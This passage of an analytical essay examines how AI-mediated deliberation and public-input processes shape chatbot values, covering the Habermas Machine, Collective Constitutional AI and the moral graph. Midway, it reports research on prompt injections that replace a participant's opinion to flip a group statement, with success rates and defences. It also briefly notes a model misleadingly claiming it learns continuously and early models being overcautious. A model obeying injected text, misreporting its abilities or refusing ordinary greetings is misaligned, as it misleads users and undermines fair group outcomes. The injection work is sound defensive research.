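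Moderators without scripts may have more influence. Spada and Vreeland cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes. They also suggest that professional moderators, who are often trained in conflict resolution, may steer groups away from polarisation without meaning to. This conjecture would fit the Finnish experiment in which groups with a facilitator and discussion rules polarised less.

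Their proposed safeguards include asking moderators for their views beforehand, pairing moderators who disagree, and assigning them to groups at random. Random assignment works because the moderators' leanings partly cancel. If each of ten moderators typically shifts their own group by 10 points in a random direction, the whole panel typically shifts by about 3 points (10 divided by the square root of 10). Random assignment doesn't help if the moderators all lean the same way or if a single program runs every group.

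### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known program of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It differs from the moderators at Yale because participants never talk to each other. They write to the program, which drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse:

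1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning statements.
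5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The program uses the critiques, the opinions and the chosen statement to write revised versions, which the members rank.
7. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. The researchers trained the writing model on statements that earlier groups had rated highly. They trained the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as a chatbot's reward model.

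The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest victory. Comparing statements in pairs keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members prefer a cautious statement and two prefer a bold one, but the model has written three nearly identical versions of the cautious statement. If members voted only for their favourite, each cautious version might get one vote and the bold statement would win with two. In pairwise contests, every cautious version beats the bold one by three to two.

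The simulated election in steps 2 to 4 is harder to check. The members cast real votes in step 5, but only on statements that have already won a predicted vote, so they never see a statement that the model wrongly predicts they would dislike.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the program with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The other members preferred the program's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. This is a modest advantage over amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques.

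The program's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In three further samples, members chose the revised statement over the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. People might prefer whatever they see last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

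Members' own opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups.

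In a comparison sample of 372 people, participants read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements, and their agreement did not change. They didn't discuss the opinions, so this doesn't show that the program works better than a conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement to the program's. This is mildly encouraging for stability across procedures, although two facilitators could produce as much agreement as each other on different positions.

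Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that rankings can't show whether members worked through their differences or the program found wording they could all accept. Vague wording would make acceptance easier to get, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) has since examined the machine's statements for vagueness. The convergence in opinions is some evidence that members did more than approve a phrase, but in 60% of rounds they reported that their view had not changed.

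### What happened to minority opinions

Tessler and colleagues used software to place every opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. In the initial statements, minorities had a weight of 0.29, matching their average 29% share of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. For example, if the majority's opinions were at +1 and the minority's at −1, the statement would move from 0.42 to 0.28. The software's placements are approximate, since their correlation with people's own ratings was only 0.64.

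People's opinions moved the other way, with the initial majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority growing in 20% to 26%. A developer could therefore get two different training targets from one exercise. The final statement would lean slightly towards the minority compared with the group's initial opinions, and the members' final ratings would lean towards the majority.

### A sample resembling the UK population

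Most of the participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, the Sortition Foundation recruited 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions, and every small group used the machine to discuss the same nine questions. Agreement rose by about as much as before. Across the groups, opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five questions:

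| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that shift could be due to chance.

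Dozens of groups discussed the same questions separately, so the assembly is a rough test of stability across panels. The shared direction of the shifts counts in favour of the method. The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum, while the other three shifts were marginal. Even on asylum, the standard error with 200 people is about 3.5 points, so a second sample could easily have ended below 50%.

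The groups also had the same facilitator, so a slant in the program could have moved them all together. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements on one side of their members' opinions moved further towards that side. They found no significant link, but the estimate was in that direction and too imprecise to rule out a modest slant. The assembly heard no experts and received no evidence, so the results don't show whether an informed group would have moved the same way. They also don't show whether the shifts lasted, because the researchers surveyed people immediately after the discussions.

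### Replacing one person's opinion

Small differences in the program's input might also change a statement. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), used data from the 2023 experiments to examine deliberate tampering. The data covered 301 yes-or-no policy questions, each with three to six written opinions. Tessler's team had put each question's opinions into about 20 random orders, producing 6,020 versions of the input.

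The test did not compare these orders. For a sample of 62 questions, Gudiño-Rosero replaced one participant's opinion with a prompt injection, a text designed to control the result. Some texts told the model to disregard the other participants or to declare agreement impossible, while others used emotional appeals, invented statistics or false claims of expert support. Seven small language models then wrote group statements from the original and altered inputs. None of them was the Habermas Machine, so the results don't measure how easily someone could manipulate it. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous.

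With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the altered text changed the statement's stance in 57.9% of cases. Direct instructions and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals. The most vulnerable statements were originally ambiguous, usually because the group was evenly divided. When the altered text supported the proposal, 79% of these statements switched to agreement.

Some of the changes may have been appropriate, because the injected text took the place of a real opinion. If three people favour a policy and two oppose it, deleting one supporter leaves a tie, and a careful human mediator would also write a different statement. Gudiño-Rosero allows for the missing person when scoring the proposed remedy, which has three parts:

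| Defence | Statements that changed stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Another model detects and deletes suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| Also reduce each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Also train the writing model to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught over 99% of the injected texts and deleted no genuine opinions. But attackers can study any published detector and write texts to evade it, as Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges. The full defence also produced a different stance from the undefended model's in about 15% of cases without tampering.

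Most of the improvement came from training the model to follow the majority, which is a different aim from the Habermas Machine's. If a group splits three to two, the majority rule requires a statement that agrees with the three. A compromise that all five could endorse might count as ambiguous and therefore as an error. This probably explains part of why the thesis found that 56% of the Habermas Machine's own statements did not match the majority. A developer who adopted the remedy would get a more predictable statement but might lose the compromise that the exercise was meant to find.

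Choosing between a majority verdict and a compromise is a decision about values. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Palomo Hernández that a mediating program's goal, training data and voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further, arguing that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. They recommend using the group statements these programs produce as a compass and warn against making them binding.

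If they are right, no statement will survive every change of procedure. A developer can still expect a statement to survive changes that nobody thinks should matter, such as the order in which a program reads five opinions. A developer could test this without new participants by giving each of the 6,020 versions to the same program and counting how often the stance changed.

### Could simulated participants rerun a deliberation?

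Reordering opinions tests only the program. Testing stability across panels requires other participants, whom language models could simulate at very little cost. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then deliberates on their behalf. Klingefjord and colleagues also used a chatbot to interview people about their values. A fully simulated population involves no human participants, and the organiser can change the conditions and run the discussion again.

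Flechtner compared such simulations with people, using 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In each run, five AI agents answered a survey, and in most runs they then discussed the topic for two rounds and answered again. The 1,980 runs covered 11 combinations of models and settings. The human data came from 407 assembly members who had answered the same surveys, except for the benchmark for discussion quality, which came from a European deliberative poll.

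The main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, is higher when people who share reasons also share conclusions. Participants rate statements about the issue and rank several policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, then take the difference. The index is 1 minus twice the average difference. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.5, their index is 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8. If their rankings correlate at −0.2, it is −0.6. Two people can disagree about everything and still score highly if their conclusions differ as much as their reasons do.

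These are the results when the agents received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, except that the quality score also includes runs with simpler instructions:

| Measure | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Differences between members beforehand | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in those differences | −1.2 | +0.3 |

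The simulated agents started with about a third as much variety of opinion as the human participants, and discussion moved them slightly further apart, whereas it brought the humans closer together. A convener who judged the discussions by their transcripts might miss these differences, because the simulated discussions were about as respectful and well argued as the human ones. The index rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on contested ones such as how the Swedish city of Uppsala should respond to begging.

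The lack of variety would make results look far too stable. If differences between members are about a third as large, the variance is about an eighth as large, so a simulated panel of 100 would seem as stable as a human panel of about 800. Flechtner also used a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the models' answers, so repeated runs mostly measure variation in the model, which is much smaller than variation in the public.

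Giving the agents different personalities did not solve the problem. In a small pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner based each agent on a cluster of real survey answers. Differences between agents rose to 27.7, well above the human level, so these panels could have made human opinion look less stable than it is. Discussion raised people's agreement on policies more than their agreement on the reasons. Among the agents, it raised agreement on the reasons but did not change agreement on policies.

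Some of the gap may have other causes. Assembly members usually hear experts and have days to think, while the agents had two rounds of discussion. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but a convener would need evidence of this before using them in place of a second panel.

Simulations can still help a convener decide what to test with people. If simulated participants reverse their answer when the briefing changes, the convener should try both briefings on a small human sample. If the simulated participants keep the same answer, the convener has learned little, because they may be too alike. A stricter check would be to simulate two real exercises that gave different results, such as the Texas polls in Corpus Christi and Abilene, and see whether the simulation reproduces the difference. The convener would need unpublished results, since published ones might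 be in the model's training data.

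## Collective Constitutional AI: from 1,002 Americans to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which develops ways for the public to influence AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They turned the answers into a constitution and trained a language model on it. As far as Huang and colleagues know, it was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public. They published the votes and described their decisions in unusual detail, so we can ask how easily a different decision at each step could have changed the constitution.

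| Stage | What came out |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and screening | 1,002 participants |
| Writing and voting on Polis | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes |
| Moderation | 275 statements |
| Grouping and ranking | Two opinion groups and a score for each statement |
| Cut-off | The highest-scoring statements, containing 95 distinct ideas |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles |
| Training | One model, compared with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution |

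As usual on Polis, participants voted but had no discussion, although a policy memo by Huang and colleagues calls the process "deliberative".

Much of the evidence on how Polis shapes its results is more recent. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. Gelauff mentions Anthropic as a Polis user but doesn't say whether its conversation is one of the 119. Anthropic and CIP had also modified the software, so the study can indicate how Polis usually works but can't establish what happened in their case.

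### Screening out people unfamiliar with AI

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited a sample that resembled US adults in age, gender, income and region, but its tools didn't let the team balance the sample by race. To take part, people had to say they had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. The team added this screen after people in pilots submitted off-topic or meaningless statements, including one with the words "I don't know if you're going on vacation".

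The screen probably excluded more people than Huang and colleagues' evidence suggests. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of a product haven't also recently read about it and discussed it. The screen removed people with little interest in AI along with careless respondents. An attention check on another topic could have caught careless answers without excluding people who hadn't followed the news about chatbots. As with self-selected assemblies, a second panel recruited the same way wouldn't reveal what the excluded people wanted.

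### Did the seed statements matter?

The team started the conversation with 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without seeds had often misunderstood what kind of statement to write. Seven seeds drew on Anthropic's existing constitution, and the team tagged eight as potentially controversial, such as "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". When they announced the experiment, Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they could have chosen other examples but thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference. They reasoned that participants had submitted many more statements and that only the earliest voters would have been especially likely to see the seeds.

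The final list gives this view some support. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) are recognisable among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. The paper's record of which statements the team merged implies that about 113 of all 275 statements (41%) contributed to the final list. The seeds therefore reached the list at about the same rate as statements overall.

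Some of the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's does exist because Anthropic suggested it through the seeds, though. Seven seeds drew on Anthropic's own list, and five of them are among the nine that succeeded. "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears word for word in both constitutions. Participants were free to reject these seeds, and the other two, on conspiracy theories and non-Western perspectives, are not among the nine.

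The argument about early voters also doesn't account for a change the team had made to Polis. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could write one. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant that the first participants read all 21 seeds before writing anything. Their statements then became examples for the people who came next, so the seeds could have influenced the topics and tone of later statements even when the writers had seen few seeds.

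A seed statement can affect the outcome even if it is left out of the constitution. Votes on controversial seeds may have helped determine which opinion group each participant was placed in, and every statement's score depended on those groups. Huang and colleagues give two examples of public statements that they left out because the groups disagreed, but both are in fact seeds that the team wrote. One puts the common good above individual rights, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

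Anthropic and CIP's approach to seeding was fairly typical. Conveners in Gelauff's conversations wrote a median of 23 seeds. Participants disagreed in 29% of their votes on those seeds, compared with 17% of their votes on other participants' statements. Perhaps conveners are more willing to write something contentious, or perhaps people who have just read a series of agreeable statements tend to write another. Gelauff's data can't distinguish these explanations. Anthropic and CIP could have tested the effect of their seeds by splitting the sample at random, giving each half a different set and comparing the two resulting constitutions.

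### From 1,127 statements to 275

CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, meaningless, duplicated, irrelevant or technically impossible, and reworded others so it could keep them. For instance, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

About a quarter of the statements were kept, compared with 38% in the conversations for which Gelauff reports approvals. One reason may be that these participants wrote more statements, averaging more than one each, whereas only 16% of Gelauff's participants wrote any.

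Some of the removals were debatable. For example, the team excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model could not do so. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but whether an AI should report its users to the police is a question about values, and the public constitution has no principle on it.

There is some general evidence that moderators don't simply remove unpopular opinions. Gelauff compared rejected statements with others in the same conversation that had received as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people had passed on them, while disagreement did not differ significantly. This would be consistent with moderators removing confusing statements. But the comparison covers only statements that at least ten other people had voted on before the rejection, and moderators often reject a statement before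 anyone has seen it.

### Two opinion groups and a cut-off

The team ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the estimated shares agreeing in each group. For a statement s, the formula is:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

A pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does. Polis's standard method produced two groups. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

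To decide how many statements to keep, the team had two people separately break them down into distinct ideas and resolve their differences by discussion. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 such ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. Huang and colleagues wanted to compare the two constitutions, and they worried that training might fail on a list of a very different length. These are sensible engineering reasons, but as a result the length of a document written by Anthropic's staff determined how much agreement a public principle needed.

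Lowering the cut-off slightly, from 0.723 to 0.70, would also have admitted perhaps two dozen more statements. Half of the 275 statements scored above 0.70, but about 113 contributed to the constitution.

Small changes in the opinion groups can also reorder statements near the cut-off. Suppose 90% of the first group and 81% of the second agree with statement A, while 85% of each group agree with statement B:

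- A scores 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.729.
- B scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225.

A leads, and a cut-off of 0.723 admits A and excludes B. Now suppose the software divides the second group into two equal halves. In one half 90% agree with A and in the other 72% do, which still averages 81%. Support for B is 85% in both halves:

- A scores 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.583.
- B scores 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614.

B now ranks above A, although nobody has changed a vote. Both scores have fallen, but only the change in order matters to a team that takes statements from the top of the ranking until it has 95 ideas, because B could now take A's place in the constitution.

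Gelauff's results suggest that the number of groups often depends on details of the software. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous groups, so the final groups depend partly on the order of the votes. Gelauff took the final votes from 112 conversations and grouped them afresh, keeping Polis's other rules the same. This produced the same number of groups as Polis had reported in 70 conversations, more in 33, and fewer in 9. Gelauff doesn't argue that the new groupings are more accurate than Polis's, and there is no correct answer to compare them with, so there is no obvious reason to prefer either set.

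Gelauff also could not reconstruct the reported groups from the files that Polis normally exports. Huang and colleagues were more open than most conveners because they published their calculations as well as the votes. Anyone could rerun their ranking with three, four or five groups and count how many of the 75 principles remain.

According to *Opinion Groups*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, the groups help participants see where they stand and find common ground. The exact boundaries matter less for that purpose. Someone reading a report can see that 0.729 and 0.7225 are practically equal, but a cut-off between them treats one statement as the public's view and discards the other.

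### Which statements people saw

Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, although 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 people is about 38. With either figure, the average participant voted on less than a seventh of the 275 statements, and Polis selected which ones.

Gelauff worked out from the source code how Polis makes this choice. Suppose a statement has received S votes, of which A were "agree" and P were "pass". The software calculates:

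- a = (A + 1) / (S + 2), a cautious estimate of the share who agree
- p = (P + 1) / (S + 2), a cautious estimate of the share who pass
- priority = [a × (1 − p) × (E + 1) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

E, the extremity, is higher for statements that separate participants on the opinion map. The last factor gives new statements a boost that shrinks as they receive votes. The higher a statement's priority, the more likely Polis is to show it next.

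The formula strongly favours popular statements. If two statements have the same extremity and ten votes each, one that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with. Early passes lower a statement's priority even more than disagreement does. After five votes, a statement that all five voters agreed with has 1,296 times the priority of one that all five passed on.

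This doesn't directly raise a popular statement's score, since the additional people who see it can still disagree. It mainly makes the score more reliable, because more people vote on the statement. A statement that happens to reach five puzzled people first may get very few further votes, so its score remains a poor estimate of what the whole sample would have thought.

Polis has normally used this weighting since 2018, except between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug switched it off. Huang and colleagues describe only one change to the voting process, the 30-vote minimum, so the weighting probably applied to their conversation.

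### How much agreement was there?

Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the difference between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. A statement with 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing scores 0.25, which was the median across their statements. They suggest that public participation in AI development could "potentially transcend partisan divides".

High agreement is common on Polis whatever the subject. In Gelauff's conversations, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Part of the consensus may therefore come from asking people to judge short, mostly well-meaning sentences. Most people will agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind, but separate votes on those statements don't show what they would want when the two conflict.

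*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes a project whose organisers chose not to seek consensus because they feared that doing so would hide the range of opinion. Chatham House, a British policy institute, and the Taiwanese participation group vTaiwan sorted Polis statements by theme and displayed them all as a starting point for in-person negotiations. Such a display is harder to train a model on than a list of principles, but it would show which disagreements the list leaves out. *Computing Consensus* (2026) makes the broader criticism that technologists who promise to save democracy with AI are also promoting a particular idea of what democracy is.

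### Other ways to choose from incomplete votes

Group-aware consensus is one of several methods for selecting statements when nobody has voted on all of them. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) treat the statements as candidates in a committee election. Choosing the statements with the most approval can leave out a large minority. If 51% of people agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, every selected statement may come from the first set.

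Their method builds on proportional approval voting, which counts the first selected statement a person approves of as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. A statement approved by 30 people who like none of those selected so far adds 30 points, while one approved by 60 people who already like two each adds only 20.

Missing votes make this difficult, because the software needs data on which statements the same people like. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a convener decides in advance which statements each person will see, guaranteeing fair representation can take an impractical number of voters. Their method instead uses the votes so far to choose which statements to show next. They tested it on 13 Polis datasets, with missing votes filled in by statistical estimates, and gave the method only 20 votes per person. It satisfied a condition that guarantees fair representation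 in 83% of trials. Choosing the most popular statements satisfied the condition in 62%, even with all the votes.

For these tests, Halpern and colleagues removed statements that more than 60% of participants had approved, because universally popular statements make fair representation too easy. The same rule would have removed every statement that Huang and colleagues selected, since a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in each group. A proportional method would probably have given more space to opinions that only part of the public held. That might be better in a report to a developer's board, but in a constitution it could mean telling a model to put the common good first in one principle and individual liberty first in another, without explaining when each applies.

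*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared six selection rules on the same American opinions about protests. No rule was best by every measure. On contested questions, choosing the most popular statements left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, and sometimes more. A "bridging" rule did better. It ranks statements by their lowest support in any political group, so it resembles group-aware consensus. Rules designed for proportional representation usually did better still when they could select only a few statements.

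All the rules represented people better on questions where most opinions were already popular. If this also holds for AI values, changing the rule would hardly affect whether the constitution included honesty, but it could easily affect whether it mentioned marginalised communities or free speech, both of which appeared in seed statements that failed.

Participants may also have opinions about the rules. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by one from Polis.

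### From 95 ideas to 75 principles

Three people separately merged similar statements and then agreed on a final version. In the paper's lists, 72 statements became 34 principles, and each of the other 41 principles came from one statement. For example, three statements about racism and sexism became one principle, and ten about objectivity became four.

Merging statements into principles changes how much emphasis an idea gets. If training uses every principle equally often, an idea that appears in more principles has more influence. Objectivity was the subject of 10 of the 113 statements (9%) but only 4 of the 75 principles (5%). The three statements about access for disabled people became one principle, so their share fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

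Huang and colleagues merged duplicate statements because participants saw different parts of the list and could repeat an idea without knowing that others had already submitted it. The team didn't want such accidents to determine an idea's weight. But they admitted that keeping the duplicates would in some ways have reflected majority opinion better, and they weren't sure they had made the right choice. Anthropic's constitution still had repetitions, including six uses of "harmless". The team also considered giving higher-scoring principles more weight during training, which would have made the exact cut-off less important.

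Before rewording the statements as instructions, the team considered keeping the participants' words and asking for "the response that's most consistent with" each statement. This would have required less editing but departed from a constitution style they knew worked.

The team estimated that the two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The estimate is approximate because the researchers labelled each principle with a word or two and had to agree on borderline cases. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, access for disabled people and describing good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. It had no close equivalent of Anthropic's principles about children or medical advice.

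### Two constitutions, two models

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, keeping the other data, the settings and the number of training steps the same. It also tested an existing product, Claude Instant 1.2, as a check that the training had worked:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
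| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Elo, a rating system from chess, is used here to summarise which model's answers people preferred. Claude Instant is set at 0, and the other ratings have margins of error of about 9 points. The 22-point harmlessness gap means people would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The paper describes this difference as only just statistically significant, while the original announcement reported no significant differences in helpfulness or harmlessness.

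The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. The largest reductions were for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues call the difference clear but small, and suggest that the principle on disability may explain part of it. On a test of political opinions, the two models leaned towards the same groups, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every group. The researchers think this was because the public model more often declined to give an opinion.

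CIP called the experiment a success, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public model's equal or better performance points towards more democratic AI alignment. The results suggest that a developer can use a public constitution without making a model noticeably less capable. They are weaker evidence that the public's principles caused the improvements. Anthropic trained only one model on each list, so we don't know how much two models trained on the same list would have differed by chance. The results for the nine bias categories aren't independent confirmations either, since they all come from the same pair of models.

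### Was the training insensitive, or were the tests?

The two constitutions differed in half of their concepts, but the models trained on them scored nearly the same on most tests. The choice of constitution may have only a weak effect on the trained model, or the tests may have measured things that the constitutions hardly affect.

The tests were limited. Neither list contains a principle that should make a model much better at school mathematics, and both ask for helpful and harmless answers. The researchers did not directly test whether the public model was more objective or easier to understand, the two areas where the constitutions differed most.

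Individual answers suggest the constitution did have an effect. When a user asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the other model declined to give a view. The public model also refused to write a very scary story about death, consistent with a principle to choose the "least scary" response, while the other model wrote one. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said it was designed to learn continuously, which was misleading because its knowledge was fixed in training. Its constitution favoured answers that indicated learning and improvement, and this principle seems to have outweighed several that called for truthfulness.

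These examples don't show how often the models differed. Two of the researchers wrote prompts after studying both constitutions, specifically to draw out differences.

The training probably also limited the constitution's influence. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models and had not chosen most of them with the public's principles in mind. A principle about access for disabled people can have little effect if none of the prompts involve disability. The announcement calls using the same prompts for both models "likely a mistake". The weight of the harmlessness data in training affected both models much more than the researchers had expected. Early versions were so cautious that they responded to "hey" with an apology for their previous answers, so Anthropic reduced that weight.

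Both explanations are probably partly right. A developer could distinguish them by writing test prompts for each principle and checking how often each model follows it. Training two models on the public constitution from different random starting points would also show how much models vary by chance. If changing the constitution turned out to have little effect on the trained model, a developer would have less reason to worry about an unstable constitution, but also less reason to consult the public about it.

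### What a second panel might have changed

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with a second panel or published a reanalysis that varies the team's choices. Huang and colleagues recommend that future work test how sensitive the results are to such choices.

We can roughly estimate the effect of chance on the votes. If the votes had been evenly spread and the groups were equal in size, each statement would have received about 139 votes, or about 70 from each group. Suppose 88% of each group supports a statement, so its true score is 0.774. With 70 votes per group, the standard error is about 3.9 points for each group's percentage and about 0.05 for the combined score. A second panel would put this statement below the 0.723 cutoff about one time in seven. A statement with 95% support in each group has a score of 0.90 and would almost always pass. Statement B from the earlier example,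 at 0.7225, would pass about half the time.

A second panel would also write different statements. Ideas that many people submitted independently, such as honesty, would almost certainly return. The principle favoring "the least jealousy towards humans", which has only one surviving source, is less certain to return. A single source doesn't prove that the idea was unusual, because moderators removed duplicates, but someone could look for similar ideas among the 1,127 submissions in the published data.

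If someone runs a second panel, the first public constitution's 50% overlap with Anthropic's would be a useful baseline. If the two public constitutions shared only half of their concepts, they would be no more alike than the first one and the constitution Anthropic's staff wrote. An overlap of 80% or 90% would be good evidence that the public has priorities of its own and that this method can find them.

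Anthropic said it had added one of the public constitution's 75 principles, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3, released in 2024, but it did not adopt the whole constitution for its products. Several participants had written statements on disability rights, so this principle may well have been one of the more stable results. But Anthropic chose it, and the participants had no vote on which principles it would use.

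## Asking for reasons: the moral graph and OpenAI's surveys

People can change a choice while keeping the reason for it. A parent who cares most about a child's confidence might want a chatbot to recommend strict homework rules one month and looser ones the next, depending on which seemed more likely to help. If reasons are generally steadier than preferences, a developer should collect the reasons and train on them. The Texas utility polls gave little support to the idea that reasons are steadier, since participants revised their answers about values at least as often as their answers about policies.

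An OpenAI survey and the project that produced the moral graph both asked the public for reasons in order to shape a chatbot. In both, people responded to a program or a questionnaire without discussing the questions with each other, so the results show what a training target looks like without deliberation.

### From a slogan to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited a sample of 500 Americans that resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

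A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the researchers define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that matters to them for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open and wants an intimate setting, but only the intimacy counts as a value. When participants offered a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made and what they had paid attention to. It turned the answers into a card with a title and a short list of things to attend to, which participants could correct. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

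The lists are meant to avoid the vagueness of a principle such as "be honest". One person who values honesty may focus on the limits of the evidence, and another on how the listener could misread their words. They would agree with the same statement on Polis but get different cards. Software merged cards that seemed to describe the same value, leaving 85 cards.

### Ranking three cards

To compare the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The researchers call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it with other concerns. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew a link from B to A. The cards and the 100 links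 make up the moral graph.

Here is an example with three cards for the homework question:

- **Discipline:** attend to whether the boy finishes what he starts.
- **Curiosity:** attend to what he wants to find out.
- **Confidence:** attend to whether he believes he can succeed.

Suppose 15 people judge each story. Thirteen agree that moving from Discipline to Curiosity is a gain in wisdom, and nine agree that moving from Curiosity to Confidence is. Both steps have a majority, so the graph runs Discipline → Curiosity → Confidence. Participants in the study saw the move from discipline to curiosity as a gain in wisdom, but the Confidence card and the numbers are invented.

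By a simple count of votes, Curiosity wins by 13 to 9. The researchers instead used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Imagine a reader who starts at a random card. At each step the reader follows a link to a wiser card 85% of the time, the conventional setting, and otherwise jumps to a random card. From a card with no onward link, the reader always jumps. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it. If *t* is the share due to random jumps, which is the same for every card, the scores are:

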